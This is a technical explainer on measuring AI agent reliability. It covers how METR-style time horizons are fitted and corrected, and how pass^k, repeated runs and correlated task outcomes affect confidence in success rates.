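Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation had a mistake that also flattened the curves. The software reduced each curve's score by a penalty proportional to the square of the curve's slope. Statisticians call this regularization and use it to stop a formula from following random variation too closely. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, although METR had no good reason to expect slopes near zero.

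Suppose tests on a large number of two-hour tasks show that Opus 4.6 succeeds on 74% of them, the value on its fitted curve. If the curve's slope falls from 0.595 to 0.55 but the curve still passes through that point, the 50% horizon rises from 719 to 833 minutes and the 80% horizon falls from 70 to 67 minutes. The 99% horizon changes most in relative terms, falling from 19 to 12 seconds.

METR reports that correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to make the 50% horizons of weak models too short, because most tasks in the suite are longer than those models can handle. The 80% horizons had generally been too short for all models, especially earlier ones.

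### How much the curves disagree

Finding this mistake led METR to test how much its other choices mattered. The March note compares about a dozen ways of drawing the curve. Some keep the logistic formula but change how they fit it, for example by minimising squared errors. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% then counts only four times as much as one on a task with a predicted rate of 50%, so failures on easy tasks have less influence. Others use the Weibull or Cauchy curve, or no fixed formula at all. The simplest of these averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

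For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon than METR's usual method. The differences were generally smaller for other models, whose horizons were further from the end of the suite.

METR doesn't extend these curves beyond 80%, but the note gives enough detail to do so for four of them. The table shows the horizons before any correction for errors in the human times. METR published the corrected values and the size of each correction, so the uncorrected 50% and 80% values can be calculated by division. The values in the last two columns are extrapolated using each curve's own formula.

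| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's usual method) | 12.0 h | 70 min | 5 min | 19 seconds |
| Logistic, highest success rate 99.5% | 11.2 h | 77 min | 6 min | 11 seconds |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 8.4 h | 96 min | 15 min | 2 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 68 min | 3.5 min | 8 seconds |

The longest horizon is 1.4 times the shortest at 80%, about four times at 95%, and about 16 times at 99%. METR's published intervals for its horizons don't include this spread, because METR calculates them by resampling its tasks and runs and fitting the same kind of curve each time.

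METR also checked how well each method predicted results that were not used to fit it. For each model and task family, METR fitted the curve without that family, then compared the curve's predictions for the family with the model's real results. The logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, both by squared error and by the logarithmic score that METR uses for fitting. The Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did about as well as one another.

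The shared slope probably does best because one model's results contain too little information to estimate its slope accurately. Pooling the models reduces this random error. In this test, the shared slope gives the highest of the four 99% horizons, but a test across the whole suite provides little evidence about accuracy at 99%, because most of the predictions it checks are for much lower success rates.

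If all models share a slope, the ratio between any two of a model's horizons, such as its 50% and 80% horizons, is the same for every model, so all horizons must grow at the same rate. An analyst who wants to know whether reliability is improving more slowly than capability therefore can't assume a shared slope. METR expects true horizons at high reliability levels to grow at a similar rate to the published ones, because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. In their original study, Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%.

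### A limit on the success rate

The curve in the second row of the table allows for an agent that sometimes fails even on the easiest tasks. It multiplies the logistic probability by 0.995, so the success rate approaches 99.5% for very short tasks but never exceeds it, and there is no 99.9% horizon. If the true limit were 98.5%, the agent would have no 99% horizon either.

METR took the 0.995 figure from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. The note's analyst reports not having considered the exact value carefully, and METR's results could hardly determine it. With six runs of each of the suite's 66 single-step tasks, an agent makes 396 attempts. An agent that fails one trivial task in 200 would have a 14% chance of passing all 396, even if every outcome were independent. A few wrongly scored tasks could also make an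 agent appear to have a limit when it has none.

An ordinary logistic curve always gives a positive time horizon at any success rate below 100%, even 99.99%. Getting a horizon from the curve is therefore not evidence that the agent can reach that success rate.

### Errors in the human times

The fit treats each task's human time as exact, although many of the times are rough. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Such errors flatten the curve. If some two-hour tasks are labeled as 20 minutes, the agent will fail more often on tasks with that label than it would if the labels were correct. The longest labels also tend to be too long, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if someone overestimated it. Success on these tasks raises the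 50% horizon.

As a simple check, METR shortened every task longer than eight hours to eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%.

The March note also uses a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The analyst can't remove the errors from the human times but can add more. SIMEX has three steps:

1. Multiply the human times by random factors, and repeat this for different amounts of added error. METR made 200 altered sets of times for each amount.
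2. Fit the success curve to every set and record how the horizon changes as the error grows.
3. Extend that trend backwards to the point where there would be no error.

METR assumed that the horizon changes by a factor of *e*^(*cλ*), where *λ* is the amount of added error relative to the existing error. Removing the existing error corresponds to *λ* = −1. For Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50% horizon from 719 minutes to 458 minutes (7 hours 38 minutes), so *c* is ln(719/458), or about 0.45. Adding an equal amount of error (*λ* = 1) would raise the horizon to about 19 hours on average.

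The corrected 80% horizon was 76 minutes, so the slope rises from 0.595 to 0.77. This has a much greater effect at high percentiles. The last two columns again continue each curve by its formula:

| Curve for Opus 4.6, after SIMEX | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 7 h 38 min | 76 min | 10 min | 71 seconds |
| Logistic, highest success rate 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 85 min | 13 min | 60 seconds |
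| Logistic, same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 90 min | 14 min | 2 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 74 min | 8 min | 41 seconds |

With the usual logistic curve, the 80% horizon rises by 9% and the 99% horizon almost quadruples. The four curves also agree more closely, with the longest 99% horizon now about three times the shortest instead of 16 times. Errors in the human times may therefore have caused some of the earlier disagreement.

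These corrected figures are still very uncertain because SIMEX extrapolates a trend beyond the data. When METR added about as much error as it thought was already present, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR can't rule out a correction of anywhere from 0 to 60% for the leading models' 50% horizons, or from 0 to 50% in the opposite direction for their 80% horizons.

SIMEX also doesn't correct for a consistent bias, such as one from timing only unusually slow people. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

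### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The logistic curves above all assume that making a task ten times longer adds the same amount of difficulty whether the task is short or long. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces joined smoothly. They required the spline never to fall as tasks get longer, and used the same spline and slope for every model, so only one parameter, the model's ability, differs between models.

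The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models. An increase in the 50% horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less progress than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

METR had recommended a spline to anyone with a task suite large enough to measure high percentiles. The spline in its March comparison did not predict better than the logistic curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline for each model. The shape of a shared spline can be estimated using data from all 26 models.

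A second version also included a separate difficulty for each task, which could differ from the average for its length, and allowed for similarities between tasks in a family and between repeated runs. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the two versions gave 50% horizons substantially different from those of the straight-line method, and some were outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all three curves were nearly the same.

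That agreement is less reassuring at high percentiles. The 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 are well beyond the flat stretch, but its 95% horizon is inside it on every curve in the two tables above. If an agent's success rate falls from 95.5% on two-minute tasks to 94.5% on 30-minute tasks, for example, its 95% horizon is somewhere in between. Raising all its success rates by just over half a percentage point would move the horizon past 30 minutes, and lowering them by the same amount would move it below two minutes. Even 1,000 independent runs would leave a standard error of about 0.7 points in the success rate. The success rate is therefore much easier to measure than the horizon on a flat stretch.

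Nguyen and Fithian also question what METR's figures measure. When they rescaled their estimates of each model's ability to fit METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's figures, and closer to them than their own time horizons were. They suggest that METR's figures may be good measures of general ability even where they are not accurate time horizons. That may be enough for a user comparing two models, but deciding how long a task to delegate requires an accurate horizon.

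### Scoring a horizon at a chosen level

A curve can predict well on average and still give a poor 95% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian therefore use elementary scores, which test the horizon at one reliability level at a time. For a horizon at level *q*, the rule is:

- a failure on a task shorter than the horizon costs *q*
- a success on a task longer than the horizon costs 1 − *q*
- every other result costs nothing, and the lowest total is best

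Suppose one analyst puts an agent's 95% horizon at 5 minutes and another puts it at 15. Their scores differ only on tasks between those lengths. If the agent succeeds in 93 of 100 runs on such tasks, the 15-minute horizon gets a penalty of 7 × 0.95 = 6.65 for the failures, and the 5-minute horizon gets a penalty of 93 × 0.05 = 4.65 for the successes, so the shorter horizon scores better. With 97 successes, the penalties are 2.85 and 4.85, so the longer horizon scores better. The two tie at 95 successes. The longer horizon therefore scores better only if the agent succeeds more than 95% of the time on the disputed tasks.

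A Murphy diagram plots this score for every level between 0 and 100%. If one curve scores lower than another at every level, it is better under every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which a forecaster does best by giving honest probabilities. If their lines in the diagram cross, the better choice depends on the reliability level the user needs.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures, including elementary scores at 50% and 80%. On the Murphy diagram, they were better at nearly every level above 40%. However, most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the differences for most individual models were too uncertain to show which curve was better.

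Elementary scores become harder to use near 100%. The score at a single level is noisy, so Nguyen and Fithian averaged it over 5 percentage points on either side. At 99%, that range would extend to an impossible 104%. Failures also become very rare. If the example above used 99% horizons, two failures in 100 runs would favour the shorter horizon and none would favour the longer one. An evaluator can still use the method at 99%, but needs hundreds of different tasks close to the horizons being compared.

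### When to report a horizon

An evaluator can report a horizon if the suite contains both shorter and longer tasks of the same kind, and if the curves that predict unseen results about equally well give horizons within a factor of two of each other. The factor of two is a judgement, but it matches the uncertainty METR often finds from the choice of tasks alone. The evaluator should publish the range of estimates from these curves along with the usual interval.

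By this rule, METR can report the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6. A stronger model's 50% horizon of about a day would fail if only a handful of tasks were longer than that. The 95% horizon of Opus 4.6 fails before the correction for errors in human times, because the four curves give estimates from 3.5 to 15 minutes. After the correction, the estimates range from 8 to 14 minutes, which would pass, but all four curves ignore the flat stretch. The 99% horizon fails with or without the correction, and most of its estimates are too short to describe multi-step work.

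When a success curve doesn't give a reliable horizon, the evaluator can instead report the observed success rate for each band of task lengths, with the number of tasks and a confidence bound. For example, if an agent succeeds on 294 of 300 independent tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, its observed success rate is 98%, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 96.1%. This supports a claim that the agent is at least 95% reliable on a random task from that band. The estimate doesn't use a fitted curve, so a failure on a task outside the band, such as a five-second question, doesn't affect it.

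OpenAI reports its internal results as success rates for ranges of task length. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success rates fall steadily with task length, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of less than four hours. Estimating the 95% horizon would require OpenAI to publish results on much shorter tasks.

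## Separating hard tasks from erratic behaviour with repeated runs

A success rate of 90% on tasks of a given length can describe two very different agents. Suppose Agent A always solves 90% of the tasks and always fails the other 10%, while Agent B has a 90% chance of solving each task. With one run per task, both average 90%. With eight runs per task, Agent A passes all eight on 90% of tasks, while Agent B does so on about 43% (0.9⁸).

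These two figures are the agents' pass^8. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who used it in the customer service benchmark τ-bench. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Agent A's pass@8 is 90%, and Agent B's is almost 100%. A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore indicates erratic behaviour. Princeton's tracker shows a substantial gap for every model.

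For independent runs of a single task with success probability *p*, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the formula pass^k = *p*^*k*. An evaluator who puts an agent's average success rate over many tasks into this formula gets 43% for both agents, which is less than half the true figure for Agent A. The evaluator has to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

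If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are double successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%.

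The simpler "plug-in" estimate squares the observed success rate of 6/8, which gives 56%. This is too high on average, by *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for pass^2, and the difference can be much larger for high *k*. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 runs, the plug-in estimate of pass^20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, while the unbiased estimate is zero because the only group of 20 contains a failure.

Eight runs provide little evidence about any one task. If the agent passes all eight, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that task is

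1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 31%

If an agent succeeds in all six of METR's runs on a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 39%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 straight successes on each task.

Eight runs on each of many tasks can still show what kind of agent it is. On 100 tasks, the evaluator should expect roughly these results:

| Successes in 8 runs | Agent A | Agent B |
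|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 tasks | 43 tasks |
| 7 | 0 | 38 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

Agent B fails one time in ten on each of the 43 tasks in the first row, although its record on them looks perfect. The evaluator can see that the agent is erratic, but not that it is erratic on those tasks. The evaluator also can't estimate pass^k directly from eight runs when *k* is above eight, and has to assume how success probabilities vary between tasks.

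### How often runs of the same task agree

Nguyen and Fithian checked how often an AI model either succeeded on all its runs of a task in METR's data or failed on all of them. They calculated that this would happen for about 60% of the sets of runs if a model's success probability depended only on the length of the task and its runs were independent. The actual figure was 83%.

The expected share is already high because many tasks are much shorter or longer than a model's horizon. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, six independent runs all agree with probability *p*⁶ + (1 − *p*)⁶, which is 3% when *p* is 50%, 53% when it is 90% and 94% when it is 99%. The extra agreement means that the same model often has very different success probabilities on two tasks of the same length, or that something else makes its runs succeed or fail together. Zhao checked whether batches had this effect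 by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. The same-batch pairs didn't clearly agree more often, but the comparison would usually have missed a modest effect.

Newer benchmarks show the same mixture of stable and erratic results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks:

| Model | pass^20 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
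| Claude Opus 5 | 47.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.9% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 86.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.9% | 89.4% |

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single-run success, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20. If its chance of success were 58.3% on every task, it would pass 20 runs in a row only about once in 50,000 attempts. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks that it almost always solves. Kimi K3 solved nearly all the tasks at least once but few of them reliably. The pass^20 figures are plug-in estimates, so they are somewhat too high.

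Evaluators can also divide the variance of the results into variance between tasks and variance within tasks. For both agents in the opening example, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All of it is between tasks for Agent A and within tasks for Agent B. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within tasks for a Claude Sonnet agent, so 78% of the variance was between tasks. The agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. A single run would have shown some of the other 12 as successes, with no sign that the agent passed them inconsistently.

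This division can change when the test is repeated. In that test, the agent's score varied between runs on 25% of the 87 tasks. When the researchers retested the same configuration on 50 of those tasks, the score varied on 23 of them (46%).

Whether failures recur can also depend on the type of work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents three attempts at each analytical task and sorts the tasks into three tiers. In the "B-divert" tier, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. In the "C-stop" tier, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got each task right either three times or not at all. GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent in "C-stop" than in "A-go", while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent in "C-stop".

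A task that an agent fails every time may have a faulty scorer instead of being hard, and more runs can't distinguish the two.

### A model of task difficulty and run agreement

Nguyen and Fithian's second version of the success curve, which they call Model 2, represents both reasons why runs agree. It gives each task a difficulty *θ* and each AI model an ability *α*. The model's predicted success probability *p* on a task follows from

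ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *βθ*

where *β* is the same for every model. The difficulty *θ* is the sum of three parts:

- the average difficulty of tasks of that length, from the spline fitted to all models' results
- a random amount shared by every task in the family
- a random amount specific to the task

Both random amounts follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and their typical size can change with task length. If many models fail a task more often than expected for its length, the fit gives it a higher difficulty estimate.

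A task's difficulty doesn't fully determine a model's chance of success, because the model may happen to know the software that the task uses. Nguyen and Fithian therefore draw the model's true probability of success on each task from a beta distribution whose mean is the predicted probability *p*, and then treat the runs as independent with that true probability. The number of successes follows a beta-binomial distribution, which makes very high and very low counts more likely than a binomial distribution with the same mean would.

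A correlation *ρ* between 0 and 1 sets how far the true probabilities spread around the prediction. The parameters of the beta distribution are *pφ* and (1 − *p*)*φ*, where *φ* = (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*. The chance that two runs both succeed is

pass^2 = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is one half and *ρ* is one third, a task's true success probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Two runs of the same task then both succeed a third of the time, compared with a quarter if every task had a success probability of one half. Six runs all agree 29% of the time, compared with 3%.

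For an agent with a predicted success rate of 90%, the model gives these results:

| Correlation *ρ* | pass^2 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 54% |
| 1/3 | 84% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 85% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

The first row is for Agent B and the last is for Agent A. A small correlation *ρ* hardly changes pass^2 but raises pass^8 considerably, so an evaluator who extrapolates from two runs to eight needs to estimate *ρ* accurately. Model 2 uses one correlation for all AI models, although some may be more erratic than others. The correlation also reduces the weight of additional runs in the fit, because they partly repeat earlier results and so add less to the effective sample size.

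### A typical task or a random one

When tasks differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean either the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds. The agent's odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a typical task, 16 times better (98.5%) on an easy one, and 16 times worse (20%) on a hard one. Its average success rate is only 66%, because an easy task can raise the typical rate by at most 20 percentage points, while a hard one lowers it by 60. One hour is therefore the agent's 80% horizon for typical tasks, but its 80% horizon for tasks chosen at random is shorter.

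If the agent had a 50% chance of success on the typical task, the other two rates would be 94% and 6%, and the average would still be 50%. The two definitions therefore give the same 50% horizon when difficulty varies symmetrically, but they differ more as the reliability level rises.

In the LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated both kinds of horizon from METR's results, using a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length differ randomly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

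| 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Latest model in the first version of the post, probably Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Moss, typical task | 21.1 minutes | About 110 minutes |
| Moss, random task | 0.8 minutes | About 5 minutes |

Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons applied to typical tasks and overstated what the models could do by about a factor of ten. METR has also published a higher figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) lists METR's March 2026 horizons for the model as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%.

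### The replies from METR's statisticians

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task of about a given length and never calculates an average difficulty. In the three-task example, METR would measure a 66% success rate on one-hour tasks, not 80%.

Alexander Barry, who works with METR and wrote its March 2026 note on success curves, made the same point. A model that explicitly includes differences in difficulty has to average over them to get a horizon for randomly chosen tasks. In METR's simpler model, these differences make the fitted curve flatter, so the horizon already reflects them.

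Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR's figures were for typical tasks, but doubted that METR's curve fully captured the average over random tasks without an explicit calculation. Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the success curve supports Kwa and Barry, because if the fitted curve has the right shape, anyone can estimate the average over tasks of a given length directly from the outcomes.

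Kwa also argued that METR's horizon should be the shortest of the three, because errors in the human times flatten its curve further. Correcting those errors should give a longer horizon for random tasks, and the horizon for typical tasks should be longer still. But Moss's random-task horizons are far below METR's, and Kwa didn't know why.

The estimated spread in difficulty doesn't seem large enough to explain an 80% horizon as short as 0.8 minutes for random tasks. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes on typical tasks, its curve for those tasks has a slope of ln(4)/ln(55/21.1), or 1.45. Averaging that curve over a normal distribution with the spread that Moss found gives an 80% horizon of roughly 10 minutes for random tasks. Moss's model also gives each task its own slope, which may account for some of the remaining difference. METR's figure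 of 15 to 20 minutes is therefore probably closer to the random-task horizon than 0.8 minutes is.

### Tasks with only estimated times

Barry's own Bayesian model also used the random-task definition, but its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. Barry thought the choice of data partly explained this. His 50% horizons were often higher too, and most of the differences were within the range of uncertainty.

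Barry's main suggestion was that his results differed from Moss's because the two analyses handled tasks that no one had completed while timed differently. Barry treated these tasks separately and calculated horizons only for tasks with measured times, while Moss used one spread of difficulty for all tasks. If an expert guesses that a four-hour task takes one hour, Moss's model treats it as an unusually hard one-hour task. Such errors increase the apparent spread in difficulty and so reduce the 80% horizon for random tasks.

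Barry recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss agreed that this inaccuracy could explain shorter horizons, and thought that current 80% horizons depended heavily on an analyst's prior assumptions.

The better definition depends on how the user knows the length of a job. A company that has timed its staff on similar work can use a horizon for measured tasks. A manager who can only guess the length will make the same kind of error as METR's experts, and should use a horizon that includes that error.

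### The horizon for four successes in a row

An analyst can also fit a success curve to pass^k instead of single runs. According to Zhao, an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría does this for four runs of the same task in METR's data. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time is on average 2.33 times shorter than the usual 50% horizon in METR's older suite, and 2.39 times shorter in Time Horizon 1.1. An agent with a four-hour 50% horizon would have a four-run horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes.

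The reduction would be much larger if runs were independent given the length of the task. To succeed in all four runs half the time, the agent would need a success rate of 84% per run, since 0.84⁴ is about one half. On a logistic curve, the task length at which it reaches 84% is 5.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon if the slope is 1, and 8.7 times shorter if the slope is 0.77. If every task always had the same outcome, the four-run horizon would equal the 50% horizon. The observed factor of 2.4 is between these extremes because many tasks have stable outcomes but some don't.

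An agent whose curve has a slope between 0.77 and 1 succeeds in only 66% to 71% of single runs at its four-run horizon, so for such an agent, the four-in-a-row requirement is less strict than 80% reliability. The four-run horizon also does not measure reliability across four different tasks, where success on one is weaker evidence of success on the next.

### Why reruns of the same task differ

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates why an agent can succeed at a task once and then fail at the same task. The study used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software and web browsers. An agent based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42%.

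Removing the random variation in how three smaller models choose their words had mixed effects on pass^3, the share of tasks an agent completes in all three of three runs. It rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still had a lower pass^3 than single-run success rate, so this randomness was not the only cause of their inconsistency. Also making each agent reuse a fixed plan did not consistently help.

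They then made cosmetic changes to what the agents saw on screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and Kimi's hardly changed.

Clearer instructions had a larger effect. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the scorer would check:

| Model | Single-run success, original to clarified | pass^3, original to clarified |
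|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% to 68.1% | 45.4% to 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% to 73.1% | 61.2% to 67.3% |
| Kimi | 50.8% to 55.5% | 35.7% to 38.2% |

Dividing pass^3 by the single-run success rate shows how much of the improvement was in consistency. The ratio is 100% for an agent whose results never change. With clearer instructions, it rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude. The instructions also helped Kimi succeed more often, but they didn't make its successes more repeatable, as its ratio went from 70% to 69%.

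The rewriting used information from the scoring scripts, so part of the gain may come from telling agents about requirements a reasonable user wouldn't have had in mind. But a company that writes its own instructions can also state its requirements before concluding that an agent is erratic.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also allowed up to five retries after a failure. When Kimi learned only that it had failed, its pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 49.6%. When a simulated user explained what was wrong, it rose to 63.4%. Both retry methods rely on someone who can recognise the agent's mistakes, so the higher figures don't show how reliable it would be alone.

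Starting from the clarified instructions, two rounds of extracting and refining a plan raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude's went from 67.3% to 66.2%.

### Which figure to use for which decision

| Decision | Figure |
|---|---|
| Giving an agent many different jobs, with one attempt at each | Average success rate on random tasks, or the random-task horizon |
| Giving it one recurring job that has to work every time | pass^k for the number of repetitions |
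| Letting it retry until a check confirms success | pass@k |
| Choosing which jobs to keep from it | Separate success rates for each kind of task |

If Agents A and B each attempt 100 different jobs once, both should fail about 10. They differ when the agent has to produce the same report on 20 working days. Agent A has a 90% chance of getting it right on all 20 days, while Agent B has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). A company could also test Agent A on the report before relying on it, because the first run would show whether it can do the job. With Agent B, even eight successful trials would be weak evidence about the next 20 days.

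Agent B is better if the company can check each result and try again. One retry raises its success rate from 90% to 99%, and a second raises it to 99.9%, while Agent A stays at 90%. This works only if the check recognises failures and a failed attempt does no lasting damage. If a failed attempt has already sent a payment, for example, a retry may send it again.

Withholding certain jobs helps only with Agent A. The company would need to check Agent B's work or give it clearer instructions.

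A typical-task horizon is not enough for any of these decisions, because a user rarely knows before delegating a job whether it is unusually hard for its length. It becomes useful once the user has evidence about the difficulty, for example when the agent has already done several jobs of the same kind.

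## Correcting the estimates when test outcomes are related

An agent that passes 300 different tasks in a row meets the zero-failure rule for claiming 99% reliability, but the rule assumes that outcomes are independent. If the 300 tasks are ten variations on each of 30 problems, they provide less evidence than 300 independent tasks would. The average success rate can still be right, but an interval calculated as if the outcomes were independent will be too narrow.

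Test outcomes can be related for at least four reasons:

| What the outcomes share | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The agent lacks a skill the task needs and fails every run | More tasks instead of more runs |
| The task family | Several tasks use a software package that the agent misunderstands | More families |
| The infrastructure | A server fails while a batch of runs is in progress | Spreading runs over days and machines |
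| The scorer | A scoring model accepts plausible but wrong answers on many tasks | Checking a sample by hand or with a different scorer |

Asking the same scoring model repeatedly and taking a majority vote does little to correct its errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), each language model judged every answer in a benchmark ten times. The ten judgements contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and its instructions.

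### The design effect

The correlation *r* between two yes-or-no outcomes is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks and *r* is 0.3 within a family. If the agent fails on one task, the probability that it fails on another task in that family rises from 1% to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 31%.

Let *v* be the variance of a single outcome, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for an agent with success rate *p*. The number of successes in a family of *m* independent tasks has variance *mv*. If the outcomes are related, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different tasks adds *rv*, so the variance is

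*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965 on surveys that sample people in groups. Dividing the number of outcomes *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

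For task families of ten with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same family, the design effect is 3.7. The standard error is therefore √3.7, or about 1.9, times what it would be for independent tasks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which assumes independence, will contain the true success rate only about 69% of the time.

When families differ in size, analysts often use the average size for *m*, but this can greatly understate the design effect. For example, a set of 100 tasks might contain five families of 16 tasks each and 20 unrelated tasks. If each unrelated task counts as a family of one, the average family has four tasks, which gives a design effect of 1.9 at a correlation of 0.3. Adding up the variances family by family gives 4.6, because most of the tasks are in large families.

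The formula also applies to repeated runs when the runs of each task are treated as a group. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses it this way in an experiment on code editing. The correlation between runs of the same task is then the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains. That share was 78% in the previous section's test of a Claude Sonnet agent on 87 tasks. With five runs per task, the design effect is 4.1, so the 435 runs gave about as much information as 105 independent runs. Even unlimited runs of those tasks would have given only as much as 87/0.78, or about 111, independent runs.

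### No failures on 300 tasks in 30 families

If an agent passes all 300 tasks and they are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1.0%. With 30 families of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 300/3.7, or 81. Putting 81 into the zero-failure rule gives

1 − 0.05^(1/81) = 3.6%

A beta-binomial model, of the kind that Nguyen and Fithian use for repeated runs, gives a lower bound. Here each family has its own failure rate, which comes from a beta distribution with mean *q*. With *φ* = (1 − *r*)/*r* = 2.33 and *b* = (1 − *q*)*φ*, the agent passes all ten tasks in a family with probability

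(*b*/*φ*) × ((*b* + 1)/(*φ* + 1)) × … × ((*b* + 9)/(*φ* + 9))

The upper bound is the failure rate *q* at which there is a 5% chance that none of the 30 families produces a failure. Each family must then have a 90.5% chance of producing no failures, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. This corresponds to a *q* of 2.3%.

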